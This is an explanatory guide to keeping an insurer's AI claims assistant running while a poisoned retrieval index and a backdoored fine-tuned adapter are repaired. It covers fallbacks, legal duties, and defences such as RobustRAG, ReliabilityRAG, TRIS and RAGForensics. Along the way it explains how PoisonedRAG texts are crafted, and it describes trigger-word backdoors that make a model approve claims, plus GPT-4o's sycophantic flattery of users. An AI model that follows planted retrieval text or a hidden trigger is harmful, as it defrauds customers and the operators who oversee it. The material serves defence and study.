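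Few people would want a medical line to keep running with nearly half its answers corrupted, so the operator should look for something better than either leaving the model on or simply switching it off. NIST asks organizations to consider alternatives that don't use AI. Having nurses answer the phone would lower c and make it much safer to switch the model off. But nurses can take a limited number of calls, so c rises again as the queue grows. An operator whose outages can endanger people should arrange that staffing in advance.

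### Closing the whole service

There is a good case for closing the whole assistant without calculating which functions to keep, because a closed assistant gives no new false answers. Choosing by function assumes that staff know which part the attacker altered and that the functions are separate. The insurer's functions all use one model, so an altered adapter could affect answers about opening hours as well as payments. Software also has to separate repair questions from the rest, and it will miss some. An attacker who still has access can watch what the insurer switches off and attack something else.

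In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline and apologized after users baited it into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release, according to NPR. Tay did little except chat, so there was hardly any separate function to keep running.

The case for staying open gets stronger the longer the repair takes. Over three weeks, the difference between the reduced service and a shutdown is about 970,000 euros on the insurer's figures. Customers also still need answers, and some will ask a general chatbot without access to their policy. If every alarm shuts down the assistant, clerks will hesitate to raise one, and an attacker only has to plant one suspicious document to shut it down.

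A full shutdown is right while staff don't know which part the attacker altered, or when every function depends on that part and they have no clean replacement. The insurer can then reopen functions one at a time as it gathers evidence about each. On the ninth day it knows that the false listings came through the partner's feed, so shutting everything down would be excessive. If the first sign had been strange answers on several unrelated subjects, shutting down the assistant for the afternoon would have been wiser.

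### Failing closed and failing open

When a check stops working, the insurer faces a similar choice between failing open and failing closed. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, because people may be trapped behind it, while a lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

Failing open is better only if the rate of harmful answers without the check is below the same limit as in the calculation, (b + c)/h. A check on the assistant's tone can fail open because a brusque answer does little harm, but the check that compares a payee with the customer's file must fail closed.

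Ordinary traffic is a poor guide to that rate. Suppose the personal-data filter normally stops one leak in every 10,000 answers. At 500 euros a leak, the calculation favours failing open. But an attacker who can crash the filter will do so just before asking for customers' data, and leaks will then be far more frequent. Leaks also can't be undone, so this filter should fail closed as well.

Failing closed also has drawbacks. Anyone who can crash the check can shut down the service, and staff who grow tired of false refusals may disable the check permanently. The insurer can limit both problems by refusing only requests that need the missing check. If the payee check is down, for example, the assistant can still explain a policy.

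Only a check that runs before an action can fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action if the check itself breaks. On the evening of the Grok incident, xAI said it was removing posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). If the removal process breaks down, offensive posts stay up, whereas a check before posting can hold back every post until it works again.

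Because an altered check keeps running, someone has to declare it out of use before either rule takes effect.

### What law and standards require

The most specific European rules on stopping an AI system are in the EU's AI Act. They cover systems the Act classes as high-risk and don't apply yet. *Article 14* of the Act, on human oversight, requires these systems to be designed so that people can override their output, decide not to use them, or halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An assistant that pays claims needs a planned safe state because, if it stops halfway through a payment, the money may be gone while the claim is still marked as unpaid, and a clerk could pay it again.

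The Act is less demanding about fallbacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but backup or fail-safe plans are only one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, with measures, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of training data. The insurer's false listings were in the retrieval index, not the training data, so the general duty to resist outsiders would probably cover them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

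The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They must also notify the provider and the authorities. The article refers to suspending the system, so it is unclear whether switching off one function is enough. Financial institutions can meet the article's monitoring duty by following financial services law, but this exception mentions only monitoring, so they may still have to suspend the system.

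The EU postponed all three articles in July 2026. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Annex III includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so an assistant for car insurance claims would probably fall outside it.

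Parts of the AI Act already apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the bans on certain practices, a duty to support staff's AI literacy, and rules for suppliers of general-purpose models. Most of the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. None of these creates a general duty to stop a compromised assistant. Most EU insurers are also covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to maintain backups and plans for keeping critical functions running when their computer systems fail.

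In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces its item Manage 2.4, which calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. "Supersede" here means "bypass". The insurer could bypass the assistant's garage answers by using a list that staff have checked, disconnect the claims plugin, or turn off the whole assistant. NIST is revising the framework and says the suggestions in its playbook are neither a checklist nor a complete set of steps.

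NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more concrete. Under control CP-12, the system enters a safe mode with restricted operations when it detects certain conditions. SI-17 requires fail-safe procedures, such as alerting an operator and telling that person what to do next, for particular failures. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue and private firms may, but neither control is in its standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so even an agency adopts them only if it decides it needs them. The organization has to define the triggers and restrictions for both controls. The insurer's list of degraded modes already supplies the restrictions, and the limits on r can help it set the triggers.

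## Serving while a poisoned retrieval index is repaired

By the end of the first hour, the insurer's assistant has stopped searching the partner's documents and paying claims. But the false listings are still in the index, and nobody knows yet whether the partner's feed was the attacker's only way in. Cleaning the index will take days. Until then, the manager has to decide what, if anything, the assistant reads before it answers.

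### How a few planted texts take over a question

An attacker can corrupt retrieval from an index of 200,000 documents by adding only a few texts, because the service fetches only the K chunks nearest to each question. K may be as low as 5. When it is, an attacker who places five texts closer to a question than any genuine text controls everything the model receives from the index for that question.

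*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack, builds each planted text from two pieces. The first piece gets the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software can copy the expected question, because a text that opens with "Which garage may repair my car?" has an embedding close to that of the question. An attacker who has the embedding model can adjust the wording to bring the two embeddings even closer. The second piece leads the model to the false answer, and the attacker can have a language model write it.

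According to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), five such texts per question are enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. The paper's own test fetched 50 texts per question, which gave the genuine ones more chance to influence the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo still gave the attacker's answer to 64–87% of the targeted questions, depending on the dataset, and its share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. On one dataset, the attack never worked with one planted text among the 50, but it worked 66% of the time with five.

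Newer attacks loosen the need to guess the exact question. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe several:

- CorpusPoison tunes a few passages so that many different questions retrieve them.
- GASLITE works like search-engine spam and targets every question about a concept, such as car repairs.
- AbvDecoding writes fluent documents that both rank highly and steer the answer, so a filter for clumsy text is likely to miss them.
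- A single "blocker" document can make the model refuse to answer a chosen question.
- Some attacks hide instructions in text that people can't see, so a clerk who opens the document finds nothing wrong.

The insurer's attacker didn't need any of this. A listing for an approved garage in the right town already closely matches the customer's question and contains nothing that would lead the model to reject it. Defences that look for copied questions or odd wording would probably miss it.

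### Answering without documents

In closed-book answering, the model answers without using the index, so nothing planted there can reach the customer. This also costs slightly less than normal service because the model has less text to process. But it may get policy terms wrong.

If a wrong statement about cover costs 500 euros whatever caused it, the 0.6% limit from the first-hour calculation also applies to mistakes that the poisoning didn't cause. GPT-3.5-turbo got 18–26% of its answers wrong in the TRIS tests even with clean documents about public facts. Closed-book answers about a particular policy are very unlikely to meet the limit, so in this mode the model has to abstain from anything beyond general explanations.

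Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. Cui and Liu gave six models poisoned documents from two question sets and found that the choice of model affected the outcomes more than the choice of attack. Google's Gemma abstained on at most 3% of questions, and on the easier set it gave the planted answer 86–95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 21–49%. GPT-5-mini abstained on 88–97% and gave the planted answer on at most about 10%.

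GPT-5-mini's result is less reassuring than it looks because every question was tested with poisoned documents, so the figures don't show whether the model noticed something wrong or would have refused anyway. An assistant that refused nine out of ten ordinary questions would be safe but nearly useless. The insurer should therefore test its model on questions it can answer from the material it has and on questions it can't, and count refusals in both sets.

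Irrelevant documents are a separate hazard because they can be worse than no documents. When Cui and Liu increased the number of retrieved passages, the models generally abstained less. On the harder question set, this often led to more answers that matched none of the planted claims and couldn't be traced to a source. A search always returns its nearest chunks, even when nothing in the index answers the question. With the partner's documents excluded, a question about garages might retrieve a page on repair limits and a list of claims offices, and the model could make up a recommendation from them. The service should drop chunks below a minimum similarity and tell the model that it has no garage information.

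### Serving from part of the index

Restoring the ten-day-old copy protects against every text planted since then, if staff have the date right. It lacks 20,000 changes, so up to a tenth of the documents could be out of date, fewer if some changed more than once. It is most reliable for stable material such as policy wordings, and least reliable for prices, opening hours and anything the insurer changed last week.

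Excluding the partner's documents from the current index loses much less. The insurer keeps every change from the two sources that nobody attacked, and customers lose only the garage listings. Each chunk needs a label with its source and date, and the software must apply the exclusion during the search. Suppose the attacker's listings are the five nearest chunks to a question. If the software fetches five chunks and then discards the partner's, none remain, and the model answers from memory even though nobody chose closed-book mode. Filtering during the search returns the five nearest chunks from permitted sources.

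The insurer could also exclude only the partner's changes from the past nine days, which would keep older garage listings available. But where a change replaced an existing listing, the index no longer holds the old text, so excluding the new version leaves a gap. Staff can fill it by searching the ten-day-old copy of the index for the partner's documents and the current index for everything else. Customers then get current policy terms and ten-day-old garage listings. The risk is that the attacker was inside the partner's systems for more than nine days and planted something earlier that nobody has found.

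A gentler approach is to rank suspect sources lower without excluding them. Ceraku, in *RAG-H*, tested this on 300 documents about cyber threats, 90 of them poisoned. The system scored each document on entry by its signature, format and source, then favoured documents that others in the collection supported. Typically, the number of poisoned documents among the five retrieved fell only from about three to two. Accuracy also fell, which Ceraku attributes to refusals being marked as wrong answers. Responses were faster because refusals are short.

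This was a small proof of concept with simulated feedback from analysts, so a larger system might do better. But a reputation score would still have ranked the false listings from the insurer's partner highly, because the partner was a trusted supplier until the ninth day. Once staff have evidence against a source, excluding it is simpler and more effective than lowering its score.

When staff don't know which source to exclude, they can build a small collection of documents that people have read. Reading 500 documents at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, so ten clerks could finish in a little over four hours. Staff can choose the 500 documents that the assistant retrieved most often before the attack. Later counts are unsafe because a successful planted text would appear near the top of any list from the past nine days. The collection should also include the short signed list of garages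 that the insurer could prepare in advance. A collection this small leaves many questions unanswered, so it is even more important that the model abstains when the documents don't contain an answer.

### Limiting what one document can do

Other methods keep the whole index in use and try to prevent a few documents from determining the answer. RobustRAG uses an approach called isolate-then-aggregate. It runs the model on the same question once for each retrieved document, so that no document affects the answer drawn from another. It then extracts keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. One planted text among ten retrieved documents can therefore affect only one of the ten answers.

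Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, build on the same idea but select whole documents, which preserves more detail than keywords do. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document alone. Documents that don't help produce "I don't know", and the system drops them.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
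3. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several groups tie for largest, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the question again, using only that group.

In the paper's example, two of five documents are corrupt. Two groups tie for largest, one with documents 1, 2 and 3 and the other with documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first group because document 3 ranks above document 5.

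The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved documents. In the attacks, one of the ten carried a planted instruction. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers to 100 questions about the news, and the last gives a quality score out of 100 for longer biographies without an attack.

| Method | No attack | Planted text ranked first | Planted text ranked last | Biographies |
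|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 |

RobustRAG's weakness with longer answers would matter to an insurer, because an explanation of cover depends on conditions and exceptions that are lost when an answer is reduced to keywords. Its results also vary with the threshold for keeping a keyword. In the comparison by Bin Munir and colleagues, a majority rule cut attack success to 1% on questions that combine several documents, but only 5% of answers were correct. In a rerun with 30 questions, a lower threshold gave 3.3% attack success and 66.7% correct answers. The majority rule gave 53.3% correct answers in the same rerun, and the researchers couldn't explain why this differed from the earlier 5%, so the 5% figure deserves little weight.

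If its comparison model made no mistakes, ReliabilityRAG would select the genuine documents whenever they were in the majority. In simulations by Shen and colleagues with realistic error rates, it could tolerate only about three planted documents in ten, or seven in twenty. PoisonedRAG's five texts would exceed that limit in a search that fetched ten documents.

Fetching more documents should help, but comparing them all gets slow because the number of possible groups doubles with each added document. For 50 documents, the system draws 20 random samples of two, favouring higher-ranked documents. It gets an answer from each sample and compares the answers. If planted documents carry a total weight of η, a sample of m documents is clean with probability (1 − η)^m, which is 0.81 for η = 0.1 and m = 2. The probability that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is then at most e^(−2 × 20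 × (0.81 − 0.5)²), or about 2%.

These limits count only the documents that answer the question. In the three question sets Shen and colleagues used, between 19% and 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. Suppose the service fetches 20 documents, five of them planted, and a quarter of the 15 genuine ones contain the answer. After the system drops the unhelpful documents, about four genuine ones and five planted ones remain, so the attacker has the majority. Counting exact matches somewhat understates the number of useful documents, but voting is weakest on questions with few good sources.

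Most of the tests used questions with one right answer, but the insurer's customer may have several approved garages to choose from. A listing for the attacker's firm doesn't contradict a listing for an honest one, so the comparison model might keep both. ReliabilityRAG also assumes that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the ranking. That is reasonable for web search, where companies have fought spam for over two decades. But a private index usually ranks documents by similarity to the question, which PoisonedRAG is designed to maximize. In one of the TRIS tests, a planted text ranked first for every question. An operator who uses ReliabilityRAG on a private index should instead rank documents by trust in their source.

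TRIS, a system from Bin Munir and colleagues, filters the retrieved texts before they reach the language model. One filter re-embeds all 50 texts with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. Another removes any text whose opening words closely match the question. An optional filter has a language model answer the question without documents, then drops texts that strongly contradict that answer.

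With the first two filters, the attack success rate fell to 3%, 14% and 4% on the three datasets, and 74%, 58% and 76% of answers were correct. Without an attack, 76%, 74% and 82% were correct. Each question took about 0.35 seconds and one call to the main model, compared with 31 to 36 calls for RobustRAG.

Most of that success came from catching copied questions. The matching filter alone cut attack success on one dataset from 67% to 4%. When the attackers reworded the question, the service still retrieved nearly all their texts, and 32% of attacks succeeded against the two filters. Adding the optional filter cut this to 15%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. TRIS also needs a fairly large set of texts to sort. When the service fetched only five, 85–93% of attacks succeeded.

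The optional filter would not help with garages. In a test on ten events that happened after the model's training, the filter had nothing from that training to compare the documents with, so it let them all through. The insurer's model has no independent information about which garages the partner approved, so the filter would also let the false listing through.

### Choosing what to serve

The costs and remaining risks of the options differ enough that the insurer can use more than one at once.

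| What the assistant reads | What can still go wrong | What customers lose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Honest mistakes about policies | Answers about their own cover | None |
| Ten-day-old copy | Texts planted before the copy | Up to 20,000 changes | Restoring and checking the copy |
| Current index without the partner | Texts planted through other sources | Garage listings | A filter inside the search |
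| 500 documents that staff have read | A false text that the readers missed | Answers on less common subjects | About 42 hours of reading |
| Whole index with RobustRAG | Planted texts win the vote | Detail in longer answers | 31–36 model calls per question |
| Whole index with ReliabilityRAG | Planted texts outnumber useful honest ones | Little, on ordinary questions | About 11 model calls per question, for ten documents |
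| Whole index with TRIS | Reworded questions, plain false listings | 2 to 16 points of accuracy | Under a second, or up to 19 more with the optional filter |

At 1,000 questions an hour, RobustRAG would need more than 30,000 model calls an hour and ReliabilityRAG about 11,000. A supplier's rate limit might rule out both, even if the operator could afford the calls.

On the ninth day, the insurer should serve policy questions from the current index without the partner's documents and answer garage questions from the signed list. It knows which source the attacker used, and excluding that source works better than keeping it and relying on a model to favor the other sources. ReliabilityRAG and TRIS are more useful when staff know that someone has poisoned the index but not where the poisoned texts came from. Even then, their failure rates are too high for payments. TRIS's best result, a 3% failure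 rate on targeted questions, would be 500 times the claims plugin's 0.006% limit if every question were targeted.

Staff should also test whether the attacker planted texts only through the partner. If the attacker used the claims handbook as well, the assistant is still serving those texts even with the partner excluded.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Traceback can test that assumption, because it finds the responsible documents whatever their source. RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues present as the first such system for RAG, needs only a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It then repeats a short loop:

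1. Retrieve the K texts nearest to the question.
2. Show a judge model the question, the wrong answer and one text at a time. Ask whether the text tries to produce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside every text that gets a yes.
4. Search again without those texts, and stop when K benign texts have been found.

The judge is instructed to ignore truth because the reported answer may be false or harmful, and a safety-trained model might otherwise object to the content instead of judging the text's influence. The prompt also includes instructions to think step by step and give a short explanation.

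Suppose K is 5 and the attacker planted five texts for the question. The first search returns all five, and the judge rejects them. The second search returns five genuine texts, and the loop ends after ten judgments. Fifty reported questions would need about 500 judgments, half of them on genuine texts. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of those 250 genuine texts, the insurer would lose about five good documents.

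Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three datasets against both versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that plants instructions instead of false facts. For each of the nine pairings of dataset and attack, they collected 50 wrong answers, with K = 5 and five planted texts per question. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 2.7% of benign texts and missed between 0% and 3.2% of planted ones, which at the worst rate would leave eight of 250 planted texts in the index.

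Older methods did much worse on some of the same tests. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability missed every planted text on one dataset. A method that asks the main model which texts it used missed about a fifth of the texts from the simpler PoisonedRAG attack.

Missing even one poisoned text during the cleanup can matter. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a single planted instruction at the top of ten documents cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 49%. Staff should therefore ask the reported question again after the cleanup. Zhang and colleagues use the same step to recognise ordinary mistakes. If the wrong answer comes back after the system has removed the suspect texts, they conclude that the attack did not cause it.

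The judge doesn't check whether a text is true, so the system depends on accurate reports. If a customer complains that the assistant said her policy excludes flood damage, and the assistant was right, the judge would flag the genuine policy wording because it led to the reported answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reports concern incorrect outputs, but a dishonest user could exploit this assumption to get true documents removed. A clerk should confirm that the answer was wrong before starting a trace, and flagged texts should go into quarantine, where staff can retrieve them.

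RAGForensics can trace poisoning only after a user notices a wrong answer and reports it, and a customer who trusts a false garage listing may do neither. It also can't trace untargeted attacks, which cause random wrong answers, because there is no fixed wrong answer for its judge to look for.

The insurer can reduce the first problem by searching its logs for answers that name the attacker's firm. Any of these may have drawn on a poisoned document, even if nobody complained. Tracing all 64,800 repair questions (300 an hour for nine days) would be wasteful, because at ten judgments each it would take 648,000 model calls. Staff could instead trace 50 answers that named the firm and check where the documents they find came from. If all of them came through the partner, the exclusion covers every poisoned document staff know about. If one came from the claims handbook, the manager has to widen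 the exclusion.

Having people read every suspect change is a serious alternative when there are few of them. The partner sent 1,800 changes during the nine days. At one a minute, ten clerks could read them all in three hours, and they would find false listings that no customer had asked about. They would still miss hidden text unless the software displayed everything the model receives.

### Disguised texts, smaller fragments and earlier warnings

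Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against attackers who adapt to it. In one test, they added a sentence claiming that the planted text would produce the correct answer. In another, they put the correct answer inside the planted text. The judge missed less than 5% of planted texts in every case.

Several of the same researchers later reported, in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a planted text and the answer. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the earlier tests added misleading material but left the false claim plainly visible.

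Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies less on what a text appears to be doing. It checks the index in batches of K texts, starting with those nearest to the question, to see whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops once enough batches have not. It then scores each text in the checked batches by averaging three measures: how close its embedding is to the question's, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. The system separates high scores from low ones automatically, so staff don't have to guess how many texts the attacker planted. The researchers report high accuracy across 15 attacks and seven datasets, including one of 16.7 million texts.

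Both systems flag whole texts, so removing what they flag can also remove genuine information. If the partner sends one document listing 40 garages and the attacker adds a single line, removing the document loses 39 or 40 genuine listings. RAGCharacter, from Cui and Liu, looks for the added line instead. During normal service, it records which passages went into each prompt. After someone reports a wrong answer, it hides one passage at a time and queries the model again until the wrong answer disappears. It repeats this with sentences, then phrases, and finally cuts the phrase down to a short fragment.

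RAGCharacter's search runs for at most three rounds. Each round tests up to five passages, five sentences and 12 phrases, followed by up to six final cuts. On the easier of two datasets, its average overlap score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across five attacks, where 1 means that it marked exactly the planted text. On the harder one, the range was 0.69 to 0.96. Methods that flag whole passages scored far lower, but mainly because they aren't designed to locate the planted fragment. The insurer could use RAGCharacter to repair long documents from the partner, though a clerk should still read what remains.

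All of these systems act only after someone notices a wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that tries to detect poisoning before then. TRACE measures how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in the retrieved documents affects the model's tendency to begin an answer. If the same influential words recur in several documents, and a second check confirms their effect, TRACE flags the set of documents as poisoned. The recurring words are often the attacker's intended answer.

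TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 17 for RAGForensics on the same models. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator that rents a closed model can't use it. It also flags a set of documents without identifying which of them to remove.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using TRACE live. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. If 20 of the insurer's 1,000 questions an hour retrieved poisoned documents, TRACE would catch about 18 of them and raise about 129 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. In a small test where several genuine documents agreed on the answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Policy documents repeat the same terms, so the insurer's rate would probably be closer to 39% than 13%. TRACE would therefore be better suited to checking logged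 questions each night than to blocking answers live.

### Rebuilding the index

Removing the documents that traceback finds may be enough to stop the known wrong answers, but it leaves behind any bad documents that the judge missed or nobody reported. It also can't restore genuine listings that the attacker overwrote. Rebuilding the index avoids these problems by selecting documents according to where they came from and when, rather than trying to recognise every bad one.

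The insurer first loads the ten-day-old copy into a separate index and leaves the poisoned index untouched as evidence. Of the 20,000 changes missing from the copy, 18,000 came from the policy wordings and the claims handbook. Staff can replay these, applying them again from the log in their original order because a later change may correct or delete an earlier one. The software has to use the embedding model saved with the copy.

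New changes keep arriving during the replay. The two trusted sources send 1,800 a day, or 75 an hour. If the software processes 1,000 changes an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 925 an hour, so the replay takes about 19.5 hours instead of 18. The delay is longer with slower software, and if the insurer's software processed only 75 changes an hour, it would never catch up.

Trusted sources can carry the attacker's information too. During the nine days, someone may have copied the false garage's details into the claims handbook in good faith. Before the replay, staff should search the 18,000 changes for the garage's name, address, telephone number and bank account, and hold back any that match.

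The other 2,000 changes came through the partner's feed, and the insurer holds them for review. About 200 of them date from the day before the first false listing. These are probably genuine, but the insurer still holds them because the attacker may already have been inside the partner's systems by then. The same doubt applies to the older partner documents in the saved copy, so the assistant should continue to exclude them until staff have checked a sample.

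Checking a listing takes longer than reading it, because a clerk has to confirm the details with the garage or an independent record. If each check takes ten minutes, one clerk can check 40 changes a day. The partner still sends 200 a day, which the insurer stores without adding them to the index. Five clerks would only keep pace with the new changes. Ten clerks would check 400 a day and clear the backlog in ten days. They should begin with new garages and changed bank details, since those are the most useful to a thief.

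The partner might shorten the wait by securing its systems and sending a complete new set of listings. The insurer could then compare this set with the ten-day-old copy and check only the differences. But if the attacker altered the records the partner used to make the new set, the false garage will be in it too, and would look more trustworthy than before because it came in a new file from a repaired system.

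## Serving while a poisoned fine-tuned model is replaced

While clerks check the partner's listings, other staff search the rest of the service for damage and find some in the adapter's training data. The insurer trains a new adapter about every three months. It trained the current one on the fifth day of the attack, using 50,000 conversations, including 3,000 from the partner's repair hotline. In 250 of those, the customer's message contains a made-up word, "brastine", and the reply approves the claim without asking for photographs or an estimate. These figures, like the insurer's others, are illustrative. Payments are off, but a clerk who reads "approved" in the record may pay anyway. The insurer can't remove these 250 conversations from the trained weights the way it could exclude false documents from a search.

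### How a trigger hides a behaviour

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar poisons part of the training data by adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and making the reply agree with the user. The finished model then accepts almost any wrong capital when the phrase is present. When the phrase is absent, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, much as it would have without the poisoned data, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

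The behaviour stays hidden because the training data contrasts examples that have the trigger with examples that don't. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained their test models on the same instructions twice, once with the trigger and a bad answer, and once with no trigger and a normal answer. The insurer's attacker hardly needs to supply the normal examples, because the assistant already asks for photographs in the other 49,750 conversations.

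Triggers can also look harmless. Hughes and colleagues used the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, and a style of slang. In another test, they trained a model on phrases such as "President Biden" and then tried "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. Khilar also thinks it plausible that training on one trigger makes near-variants work. The insurer should block messages that contain "brastine", but blocking one spelling is a poor reason to keep the adapter in service.

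### What the 250-document study tested

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.), the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with genuine text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish.

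The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The team's fine-tuning tests are closer to the insurer's case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern. The insurer therefore couldn't have protected itself by adding more clean conversations.

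The number 250 is not a safety threshold, though, because it comes from pretraining and from a backdoor that only produces gibberish. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues didn't test agents that take harmful actions in particular circumstances. In a smaller test, their pretraining backdoor did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also note that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could reach a company's fine-tuning data than about how easily one could alter public web pages. An attacker might need far fewer than 250 conversations, or more, to make an assistant approve claims.

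### What can take the model's place

Once staff have copied the suspect weights as evidence, the insurer has four possible substitutes. The times below are estimates for a service of its size.

| Substitute | Time to switch | Skill lost | Safety training lost | Weaknesses that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone, with the adapter detached | Minutes, if the software loads the adapter separately | Knowledge of the insurer's products and claim steps | All the refusals that the insurer taught | Every fault that any adapter had corrected |
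| Earlier adapter | Minutes to an hour, if its matching base model is at hand | Whatever the insurer taught since | Refusals added since | Faults that the newer adapter had fixed |
| Base model with a longer prompt | Minutes if staff have tested the prompt, otherwise a day or more | Less than with the base model alone | The same refusals, though the prompt can restate some as instructions | The base model's faults, plus users who talk the model out of its instructions |
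| Another supplier's model | Minutes if prepared, weeks if the insurer still needs a contract | All the tuning | The insurer's and the first supplier's; the new supplier's applies instead | Tricks that the first supplier had blocked |

"Base model" can mean a raw pretrained model or one that the supplier has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many suppliers sell the second kind, and detaching the adapter from it leaves the supplier's safety training in place. A raw model has had no such training, and Souly and colleagues point out that it is expected to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text. An operator that built its own assistant from a raw model therefore can't remove the adapter and serve the public with the raw model alone.

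A longer prompt can hold product summaries, rules and a few worked examples. If it adds 3,000 tokens to each of 1,000 questions an hour, the model processes three million more tokens an hour. Suppliers often charge less for text repeated across requests, but the answers may still be slower.

Changing supplier is the most disruptive of the four options, but it is the only one that also helps if the base model is compromised. Staff can check for this by detaching the adapter and typing "brastine" again. If the model still approves the claim, the fault is in the base model or another part of the service. A standby model does not help if the insurer tuned it on the same 50,000 conversations.

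### Why a merged adapter can't be detached

Most adapters work by addition. Each layer of the base model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. The adapter adds a correction to that table, usually the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

If the software stores W and BA separately, an engineer can remove BA and recover W exactly. Many operators merge them and store only the sum, W′, because this reduces the computation for each answer. An engineer who has only the merged file can't tell how much of each number came from the adapter, just as a sum of 7 could be 5 + 2 or 4 + 3.

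An insurer that kept the adapter file can recover the base weights, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting BA from W′. If it kept the base model, it can load that instead. It can do neither if a contractor delivered only the merged model and the supplier has since withdrawn the base.

Subtraction also fails when training continued after the merge. Suppose the insurer merged the poisoned adapter and trained another on top of it the next quarter. The later adapter was trained on weights that already contained the backdoor, so subtracting the poisoned adapter's BA leaves a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The operator should save the base model and each adapter as separate files, even if the live service runs a merged copy.

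### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, which was faulty rather than the result of an attack, shows how long a model rollback can take. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

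By Sunday, OpenAI staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users got it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

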